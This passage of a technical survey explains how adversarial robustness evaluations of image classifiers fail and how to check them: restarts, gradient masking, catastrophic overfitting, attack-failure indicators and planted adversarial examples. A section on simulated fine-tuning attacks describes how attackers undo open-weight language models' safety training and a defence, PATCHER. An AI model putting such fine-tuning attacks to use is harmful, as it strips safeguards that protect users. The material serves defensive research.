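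With real models, some images are easy to attack and others are hard. The easy ones fail in the first run or two, so the curve drops and then flattens, as it would if the search had finished. Rare successes do occur in practice. The accuracy of the logit-squeezing model in the previous section fell to 5.0% only after 10,000 random starts.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports an ImageNet classifier's accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack as 43.46% with one run and 43.43% with ten. The 0.03-point drop would fit about 3% of all images being breakable with probability 0.001 per run. It would also fit about a third of all images being breakable with probability 0.0001 per run, or almost none being breakable at all. The flat restart curve alone can't distinguish these cases, although nothing suggests that this classifier was badly under-attacked.

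### Sampling error

Robust accuracy also has an ordinary sampling error, because the test images are a sample of those the model might meet. If the measured accuracy is $p$ on $N$ images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This is largest at an accuracy of 50%, the value used for the second and third columns below. The fourth column gives the chance that going from ten restarts to twenty breaks no new image in the earlier restart example, where 20% of images are breakable.

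| Test images | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% range (points) | Chance that doubling finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 | practically zero |

Doubling the restarts would break about 20 new images out of 10,000, which is a clear sign that the search has not finished. An evaluator using only 100 images would probably see no change in robust accuracy.

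The evaluator runs the short and long attacks on the same images, so the uncertainty in the doubling test depends only on the images whose outcome changes, and the standard error in the table doesn't apply. If doubling breaks $d$ more of the $N$ images, the gain is $d/N$ with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{d}/N$. For example, two new failures in 1,000 images are a gain of 0.20 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.14.

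Even if doubling changes the result for no image in the sample, it might still break some images outside it. With 95% confidence, the share it would break is below about $3/N$, or 3% for 100 images, 0.3% for 1,000 and 0.03% for 10,000. This limit applies only to the gain from one doubling. In the restart example that gain is 0.2 points, so even a precise estimate of it would leave most of the breakable images uncounted.

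### Accuracy against perturbation size

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget as a further check. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. It should also eventually reach zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. If accuracy levels off above zero, the evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly.

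The curve must also be plausible at intermediate budgets. According to the guidelines, $L_\infty$ noise of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a paper must contain an error if it reports a median distance above 9 to the nearest adversarial example. With a fixed-budget attack, a binary search over the budget for each image reduces the computation needed to draw the curve.

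An attack can pass this check and still search poorly at the budget of interest. In the earlier example, the nearest adversarial examples for five images are 3, 5, 9, 12 and 20 brightness levels away. Suppose a weak attack finds only examples twice as far away, at 6, 10, 18, 24 and 40 levels. Its accuracy curve falls steadily and reaches zero at 40 levels, as it should. But at a budget of 8, it gives an accuracy of 80% instead of the true 60%. The check detects attacks that fail even at large budgets, where a weak attack is most likely to succeed.

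### Gradient attacks against gradient-free attacks

Some attacks don't need access to the model's gradients. They either estimate them by comparing the model's scores at nearby inputs, or use only the predicted label and move along the decision boundary. An attacker who has the gradients can run these attacks too, so gradient attacks should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking if they do worse.

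The guidelines recommend comparing gradient and gradient-free attacks image by image. Suppose each attack breaks 20 of 100 images. Both give a robust accuracy of 80%, but if the two sets of images don't overlap, the gradient attack has missed 20 adversarial examples that the gradient-free attack found. The guidelines advise evaluators to examine what the missed images have in common and why the gradient attack failed on them.

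If the gradient-free attack finds nothing new, it may be too weak. It often needs many more queries than a gradient-based one, and Carlini and colleagues say that needing over 100,000 is not unusual. In 2019, they found that the best gradient-free attacks did poorly on models with random components. An evaluator whose gradient-free attack fails after 1,000 queries has learned little about the gradients.

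Random noise provides an even simpler check on the main attack. The guidelines suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images. If any of them succeeds on an image where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improvement. But random sampling will usually miss very rare errors. If one allowed perturbation in a billion causes an error, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding one.

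Pan reports such a comparison for the networks described above. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, which uses random search, broke no images that the Auto-PGD attacks had missed. This is reasonable evidence against gradient masking, and it is stronger than the flat PGD curve because random search doesn't rely on gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Developers also plot robust accuracy during adversarial training, usually once per epoch (one pass over the training data). In these plots the attack stays the same while the model changes, so the model can learn to withstand that attack without becoming robust to others.

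The clearest case is training with the one-step attack FGSM, which takes much less computation than PGD. At some point in training, accuracy under PGD may fall to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different one-step attacks and tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at a budget of 8 brightness levels.

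| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy, since the two collapsed networks had some of the highest values. But one-step training does not always fail. Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1 and found 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

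They suspect that the collapse happens because the training attack lacks variety. A step of 8 from the clean image changes each pixel value by only −8, 0 or 8, so a network can learn to be correct only at those values. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations for a collapsed network contained more intermediate values than those for a robust one. A random start produces intermediate values in training, but a step of 16 moves every pixel back to the edge of the perturbation budget.

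Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, explain the benefit of a random start differently. FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss, which gets worse with distance. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, so the approximation is more accurate. They support this by noting that training still collapses if the step is too large. This fits both explanations, because a larger step both lengthens the perturbation and removes intermediate values.

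A random start is only a partial remedy. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* that it delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th, so a developer who stopped at epoch 50 would have missed it. At a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD after one-step training with a random start, compared with 30.65% after ten-step PGD training. *SORA* (2026) lists later remedies, including stronger noise and step sizes that adapt during training.

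*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly falls to near zero, from robust overfitting, in which it declines gradually.

### How quickly the collapse happens

Pan retrained a network with one-step attacks and saved it at short intervals. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one point and the next. At a finer scale, most of the fall took about 75 batches, where a batch is the group of images used for one weight update. In another run, two checkpoints 100 batches apart gave these values:

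| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

With the cosine at zero, the one-step attack no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples that PGD could find, so the network was training on images that were almost harmless to it.

Three-step PGD also failed to reveal the problem. Measured accuracy under this attack rose to 86% even though ten-step PGD was breaking the model. Three steps of 2 levels cover only 6 of the 8 levels in the budget, which weakens the attack. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose under a single step that used the full budget.

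Wong and colleagues suggest running five-step PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early gave accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38% for the two settings that had ended at zero. Their batches contained 128 images, so each accuracy estimate has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. The check can therefore detect a fall from 40% to zero, but not a decline of a few points.

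Pan instead measures ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images every epoch. If this accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method resets the network to a running average of its earlier weights. The threshold comes from past runs, where accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points in 600 healthy epochs but dipped at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of each collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by an epoch and led to 7.94%.

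One collapse did not appear in the held-out curve. At the end of training, accuracy on the held-out images was still 59.2% under ten-step PGD, but accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Pan thinks the network had memorised the distribution of the held-out images. The longer attack on the test images could also account for some of the gap between 59.2% and 25.6%. Sampling error on 1,000 images is far too small to explain that gap.

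A few runs without collapse are also weak evidence that a training method avoids it. None of Pan's four final CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan acknowledges that this result is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. At that rate, all four runs would still avoid collapse about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$.

### Longer attacks in training

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied the number of PGD steps in the training attack and tested the resulting networks with a much stronger set of attacks. They did this with the CIFAR-10 training images alone and with 500,000 extra images. The third column below is the number of steps times the step size, in brightness levels.

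| Training steps | Step size | Maximum travel | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Robust accuracy rose with every increase in the number of steps, but the gains shrank after eight. The last increase, from 10 steps to 16, added about half a percentage point. That is roughly twice the standard deviation across ten repeated trainings with 10 steps, so the gain may be real, but it is small for 60% more attack computation.

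The table does not isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the distance the attack could travel also changed. Only the 10-step and 16-step attacks could move a pixel value the full 16 levels it may need to move from a random start. The gain of more than 2 points between four and eight steps may therefore come partly from the greater distance that eight steps could cover.

The one-step result probably reflects catastrophic overfitting. Gowal and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best against 40-step PGD on held-out images, so if training collapsed, they would have kept an early, partly trained version. The clean accuracy of 70.31% fits this, since it is close to the 71% of the networks that Wong and colleagues kept from collapsing by stopping training early. Gowal and colleagues also warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces masked gradients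 unless the developer takes special care.

Even a 40-step attack can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Gowal and colleagues compared networks trained with two different attacks, one that maximised cross-entropy and one that maximised the margin. The margin-trained network had higher accuracy under 40-step PGD (54.72% against 53.87%) but lower accuracy under stronger attacks (48.79% against 50.80%). The accuracy of another network, trained with MART, fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under stronger attacks.

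### Simulated fine-tuning attacks

A similar question arises for language models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can undo such a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful requests and answers. The attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input, and each attack step is one weight update.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a defence that simulates malicious fine-tuning during safety training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, records how its weights change, and then trains the original model to give safe answers even when those changes are added to its weights. PATCHER reuses the same recorded changes for many training updates, which makes longer simulated attacks practical.

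The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a test attack of 2,000 steps. PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack lasted 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attack was lengthened to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. At 300 steps, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 18.2%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training.

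The paper supports longer simulated attacks with a bound on the error in the gradient used for the defence:

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the relative error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks. The constants $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ describe how the losses and their gradients behave. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, and the bound falls linearly. But going from 50 steps to 300 reduces $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. The bound therefore supports the finding that longer simulated attacks help, but it doesn't explain why most of the improvement came before 300 steps.

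The paper suggests that the gains diminish because the simulated and real attacks use different data and move the weights in increasingly different directions. Consistent with this explanation, PATCHER reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench only from 76.1% to 71.4% when the attacker fine-tuned on Toxic-DPO, a dataset from a different source. The number of simulated steps is not all that matters. TAR, an earlier defence that also simulates a multi-step attack, did worse than ordinary safety training, with an attack success rate on AdvBench of 91.2% in the test where PATCHER's was 18.2%.

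## Automatic checks for failed optimisation

Many of the failures described so far leave evidence in the attack's records, such as a gradient of zero or a loss that was still rising at the last step. A program can detect this evidence without anyone studying the curves. Pintor and colleagues designed six such checks, which they call indicators of attack failure, and suggested a fix for each.

### Six indicators and their order

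| Indicator | Triggers when | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | a component with no useful derivative, or numerical instability | an approximate derivative on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the input change the loss by 10% or more on average | a random model or a jagged loss | averaging over many random draws |
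| Silent success | the attack returns a harmless point after visiting an adversarial one | an error in the attack code | returning the best point on the path |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total gain in loss | too few steps or a poor step size | more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | an attack that ignores part of the defence | a loss and stand-in that cover the whole defence |
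| Unbounded-attack failure | the attack fails even with no perturbation budget | a flat region or a poor local maximum | a different loss |

The evaluator first checks ten random images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either fault would make a full attack pointless. If even one image is affected, the attack needs repair. The evaluator then runs the attack on every test image and checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If any of these occurs, the evaluator repairs the attack and reruns it on the affected images. If these checks find nothing and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unbounded attack on ten images and reports a fault if it fails on any of them.

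The repairs for the first four indicators are routine. The last two require someone to design a loss for the particular defence, which Pintor and colleagues consider hard to automate.

Only two of the indicators need a tuned threshold. For unstable predictions, the program measures the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_{100}$ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, and computes

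$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

With four nearby points instead of 100, a loss of 0.50 at the image and losses of 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.55 at those points would give relative changes of 20%, 30%, 0% and 10%. These average 15%, so the indicator would trigger. In the group's tests, $V$ averaged 0.41 and 1.00 for the two models with unstable losses and about 0.03 or less for the others, so any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated them. Dividing by $L_0$ makes the measure independent of the scale of the loss, but it may cause a false alarm when the loss at the image is almost zero, because even a negligible change is then large in relative terms.

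When this indicator triggers, a plot of the loss can help find the cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) includes such a plot for a defence that applies random processing to its inputs. The loss surface was extremely spiky. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother but left a significant local minimum, so randomness was not the only obstacle to the attack.

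### The last-point bug

Silent success is a fault in the attack code, not the defence. It comes from the bug mentioned earlier, in which PGD code returns the last point of a run instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

The bug had a large effect on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jump between nearby inputs. The defence's measured robust accuracy was 67% on 100 images, and silent success occurred on 23 of them. Returning the adversarial points the attack had already found should therefore lower the figure to about 44%, with no extra steps.

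AutoAttack has a related problem. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This does no harm when the evaluator attacks the model directly. In a transfer attack, however, the evaluator optimises on a stand-in model and then tests the result on the real one. AutoAttack therefore discards perturbations that narrowly failed on the stand-in, even though they might have fooled the real model.

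A simple wrapper function that records the attack's best point fixes both problems. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this in *AttackBench* for 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Their wrapper also counts each attack's queries to the model, stops the attack at a fixed limit and returns the best example found by then. Implementations of the same attack could still give significantly different results, and the group found five programming errors. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute such problems to libraries that rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

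### Measuring incomplete optimisation

For an attack that raises its loss, let $B_k$ be the highest loss reached by step $k$ of a run with $n$ steps. The indicator compares the gain over the last ten steps with the gain over the whole run:

$$D(x) = \frac{B_n - B_{n-10}}{B_n - B_0}$$

It triggers if $D$ is 1% or more. Suppose a run of 14 steps gives these losses, starting with the clean image:

0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 1.20, 1.40, 1.38, 1.42, 1.41, 1.45, 1.44, 1.47, 1.46, 1.48, 1.47, 1.50

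The best loss is 1.40 at step 4 and 1.50 at step 14, so $D = 0.10/1.30 \approx 7.7\%$ and the indicator triggers. If ten more steps raise the best loss only to 1.51, $D$ falls to $0.01/1.31 \approx 0.8\%$ and the run passes.

This check can find unfinished runs that the doubling test misses. In an earlier example, an attack raised the margins of a group of images by 0.01 per step but broke none of them between steps 100 and 200. Suppose the attack uses the margin as its loss, and the margins rose from −8 to −3 in the first 100 steps. The last ten of those steps contributed 0.1 of the total gain of 5, or 2%, so the indicator triggers at step 100, although doubling the steps would not change the accuracy.

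A low $D$ is weaker evidence than a high one. PGD that circles a maximum has a $D$ of zero, although a shorter step would increase the loss. Auto-PGD can also have a low $D$ because its step size shrinks. In a 100-step run that halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final steps are 128 times smaller than the first, so they can't add much whether or not the search has finished. However, a ten-step run that makes any progress has a $D$ of 1, because the ten-step window covers the whole run.

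### Seven defences, re-evaluated

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven published defences on 100 images each, then applied the repairs and remeasured robust accuracy. They also ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss. The second column lists the main indicators that the original attack triggered, with the share of images affected.

| Defence | Main indicators | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
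|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients; unbounded attack (10/10) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable predictions (10/10); silent success (23%); incomplete optimisation (11%); unbounded attack (4/10) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable predictions (10/10); silent success (33%); incomplete optimisation (90%) | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
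| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation (100%); unbounded attack (3/10) | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | incomplete optimisation (74%); unbounded attack (8/10) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, transfer attack | transfer failure (78%) | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete optimisation (100%); unbounded attack (10/10) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

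The attack on ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to differ from one another, was the simplest to fix. It originally took ten PGD steps of 0.003, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.030 from the clean image, just short of the budget of 0.031. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. The step limit may also explain why the unbounded attack failed on three of ten images. If that attack also took ten steps of 0.003, removing the budget made no difference, because the attack couldn't move far enough to reach it.

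For k-winners-take-all, the repairs lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%, but the indicator for incomplete optimisation still triggered on 6% of images and the unbounded attack failed on two of ten. The group concludes that more steps or more smoothing could improve the attack, so 9% is probably still too high. An active indicator does not always matter, though. For the random input transformations, this indicator still triggered on a few images after the repairs, but the attack had already broken all 100.

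Two control models, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained network with 48%, triggered no indicator under 100-step PGD. The indicators also worked outside image classification. A linear detector of Android malware and a network that recognises spoken keywords triggered none. For a network that detects Windows malware, the indicators revealed unavailable gradients, silent successes on 12% of files and unbounded-attack failures on three files of ten.

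With only 100 images per defence, each accuracy has an error of up to about 10 points, but most of the drops are far larger. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. The group picked most of these defences because earlier work had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, and it set the two thresholds on the same models. Deep neural rejection was an exception because nobody had broken it before. So the experiment shows that the indicators can detect known faults, but it included too few sound evaluations to estimate reliably how often they raise false alarms.

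### Six more models, six alarms

Pintor and colleagues then attacked six more published models using Auto-PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Five indicators did not trigger for any model, but the unbounded attack failed at least twice on each model. Where two figures appear below, the first is for the cross-entropy loss and the second is for the DLR loss.

| Model | Unbounded attack failed | Robust accuracy |
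|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated training | 10/10, 10/10 | 90%, 90% |
| Training with unlabelled data | 4/10, 3/10 | 59%, 55% |
| Robust pruning | 4/10, 4/10 | 62%, 57% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 4/10, 3/10 | 62%, 59% |
| MMA training | 2/10, 2/10 | 47%, 49% |
| Data augmentation | 4/10, 5/10 | 64%, 65% |

The group calls all six evaluations unreliable. The unbounded attack certainly failed, because an adversarial example always exists without a budget and the attack didn't find one. But this doesn't show that the same attack also fails within a budget of 8/255, since the unbounded search may have to cross regions that the bounded one never enters. Auto-PGD also derives its step size from the budget, so an evaluator who removes the budget has to choose the step size another way.

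The reporting rule is also strict. If an unbounded attack failed on 10% of images at random, it would have a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ chance of failing on at least one of ten images.

AutoAttack results for RobustBench models trained with two of these methods suggest that the alarm doesn't reliably indicate how large the error is. For adversarial weight perturbation, AutoAttack gives 60.04%, very close to the 59% that Auto-PGD found here. For MMA training, the AutoAttack figure is more than 5 points below both figures in the table, yet this model had the fewest unbounded failures. AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds, so the errors could be larger in either case.

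The adversarially trained control did not trigger this indicator, so adversarial training does not always set it off. However, the control faced a different attack from the six models, which were tested with Auto-PGD. Its attack was ordinary PGD with steps of 0.03, and 100 such steps can move a pixel three times the distance from black to white. Running the same PGD attack on the six models would show whether Auto-PGD or the models caused the alarms.

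The alarm for the confidence-calibrated model probably reflects a real fault in the evaluation. This model learns to give attacked inputs low confidence, and it rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore uses a version of PGD that maximises the confidence of the adversarial example. Auto-PGD's losses are not designed to do this, so the attack can end at a point that the model rejects, and the 90% under Auto-PGD is likely to be too high.

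### Planting an adversarial example

The unbounded attack is a useful test because an adversarial example must exist, but it searches a much larger space than the real evaluation does. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead make sure that an adversarial example exists within the budget, and then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, their procedure is as follows:

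1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget around the image, and one point at a corner of the allowed set, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget.
2. Pass all these points through the original network up to its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the clean image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
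4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the clean image.

The corner point is adversarial by construction. Everything before the last layer stays the same, so any component that misleads the attack on the real defence is still there. The group also scales the new scores to the range of the old ones, because very large or very small scores can make a weak attack fail.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. A high score means little if the test is easy, so the group also measures how often random search succeeds when given roughly as many tries as the attack has queries. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it still does much better than random search at that setting.

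They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 of the evaluations failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the group broke the other two.

One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack used to evaluate it scored only 0.04. The evaluation code had not frozen the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using statistics from the current batch, so the model kept changing during the attack. Freezing these layers and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

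The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which rejects suspicious inputs. For detectors, the group runs two tests. In the first, the planted example must escape detection, and in the second, the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first test by luck, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the altered task, but it should fail the second. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

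Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test can't detect this error because its two-class model classifies every clean image correctly. The other evaluated feature scattering, the defence that Auto-PGD left at 62% and AutoAttack reduced to about 37%. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images in that test, so it was too easy to separate good attacks from bad ones.

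A failed test does not always mean that the robustness figure is badly wrong. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, even though they had broken the defences. For the model with a restricted hidden space, Auto-PGD failed to find some planted examples but still reduced robust accuracy from 32.32% to 8.16%. FAB, which found them reliably, reduced it to 0.71%.

Unlike the six indicators, this test also works for attacks that use no gradients. However, it requires a new last layer for every image, and it needs changes if the model does not end in an ordinary linear layer. Zimmermann and colleagues consider a pass necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. An attack that finds a random corner point may still miss the real model's adversarial examples, which could be harder to reach. The test would still be a good follow-up to the unbounded-attack alarms on the six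 models, since it uses the same budget as the evaluation.

### Auto-ART's checks before the attack

The six indicators and the planted test both examine an attack that someone has already chosen. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes an open-source framework that checks the model first and uses the result to decide which attacks to run. Its main check is the average length of the loss gradient over the test inputs:

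$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)\big\|_2$$

A value above 0.1 for the quantity Talluri calls FOSC counts as a sign of gradient masking. Unlike the FOSC of Wang and colleagues, this quantity includes neither the perturbation nor the budget, so it can't show whether an attack has reached a stationary point.

The framework has two further warning signs: a gap of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without access to the model's gradients, and a gradient that changes by more than 0.1 under small random noise. According to the metric definitions, the framework flags a model only if two of the three signs are present, but in the published algorithm the gradient length alone is enough. For a flagged model, the framework changes the priority of its attacks and runs a targeted selection instead of an exhaustive search.

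Talluri reports that the full set of checks detected 92% of 12 set-ups with known gradient masking, or 11 of them. Without the gradient-length check, the rate was 67%. But Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach at least 92% on 12 known set-ups, so this result does not show how well the check would work on new models. All the models tested were CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The check flagged two of ten RobustBench models, with values of 0.11 and 0.14. These were also the two least robust models, with robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21%. The gradient length may just have tracked robustness, since a model whose loss rises steeply near the image is easier to attack. The less robust of the two uses the one-step training of Wong and colleagues. Their own PGD attack gave 46.06% for a network trained this way, within 3 points of the leaderboard's 43.21%, so there is little sign of severe gradient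 masking.

The threshold also misses some of the clearest cases of masking, because it flags only large gradients. Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish, so their average length is close to zero and the model passes the check. Pintor and colleagues' check for unavailable gradients covers this case, and evaluators who use Auto-ART would benefit from adding it. Gradient length also depends on the scale of the loss, so a fixed threshold for all models is hard to justify.

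### When every check passes

A model can pass a whole list of checks and still owe its apparent robustness to a failed attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals. Its developers had tested it against five common symptoms of gradient masking:

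- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without gradients beat those with them;
- unbounded attacks fail on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples;
- larger budgets don't help the attack.

The defence showed none of these symptoms. Popovic and colleagues then attacked a version trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using ten-step PGD with five restarts and a budget of 4/255. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy model's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the same network without noise. They recommend adding such an attack to the checklist, but warn that it may still miss some cases of masking.

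The unstable-predictions indicator checks for random changes in the loss, so it might have flagged this defence. But Pintor and colleagues say their own method has the same limit, because a different, more powerful attack may still lower the model's robust accuracy even if no indicator triggers. They compare their checks to software testing, which can help remove known faults but can't guarantee that a program has no others.

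## When the search over runs and attack methods has gone far enough

Another attack might always lower the accuracy further, so an evaluator needs a way to decide when to stop trying new ones. Within a single run, FOSC can help because it shows whether a small change to the perturbation, in any direction, would still raise the loss. The search over runs and attack methods has no equivalent test because most of its choices are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Examples are the choice between cross-entropy and the margin as the loss, and between PGD and an attack that uses no gradients.

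Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, treat the outer loop as a search over a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks. In simplified form, the aim is

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[m(x_i+a(x_i))>0\big]$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the perturbation that attack $a$ returns for input $x_i$. An evaluator who has tried everything in $\mathcal{A}$ has finished searching that set, but someone may publish an attack next year that isn't in it.

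Even a fixed set of attacks can be too large to try in full. Yao and colleagues' set has eight attack algorithms, five losses, three ways of choosing target classes and a choice between scores and probabilities. That allows up to 240 combinations, not counting different step sizes, and almost 14 million sequences of three attacks. An evaluator can therefore stop either when a well-chosen list of attacks no longer finds new adversarial examples or when a proof covers every allowed perturbation.

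### Restarts, target classes and settings

Restarts are the simplest way to extend the search, but each one repeats the same method from a new starting point and so has the same weaknesses. Enough restarts can still work. Croce and Hein found only one model whose developers had reported a lower accuracy than the one measured with AutoAttack (52.81% against 52.84%). Those developers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack uses about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries.

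Choosing target classes is often a better use of the same computation. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is currently ahead, and it may switch between classes or settle on one it can't reach. A targeted attack is directed at one class for the whole run, and the evaluator repeats it for other classes. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts of Auto-PGD with one targeted run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the feature-scattering model, accuracy fell from 48.96% to 37.29%. The targeted attack also had 900 steps instead of 500, but extra steps alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. On MNIST, the untargeted runs were usually slightly better.

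The loss and step settings can matter even more. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, tuned an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They tested all 16 combinations of two losses, two optimisers and four step-size schedules on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. At a budget of 8/255, mean robust accuracy ranged from 64% to 96% across the combinations. It was 64% to 68% with the margin between scores as the loss and 83% to 96% with cross-entropy. The loss accounted for most of the range, and no optimiser or schedule made up for using cross-entropy.

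The best combination matched AutoAttack's mean of 64%. These tests used only 100 images, so a difference of a few points on one model could be due to chance. The gap between the two losses is far too large to be explained that way.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

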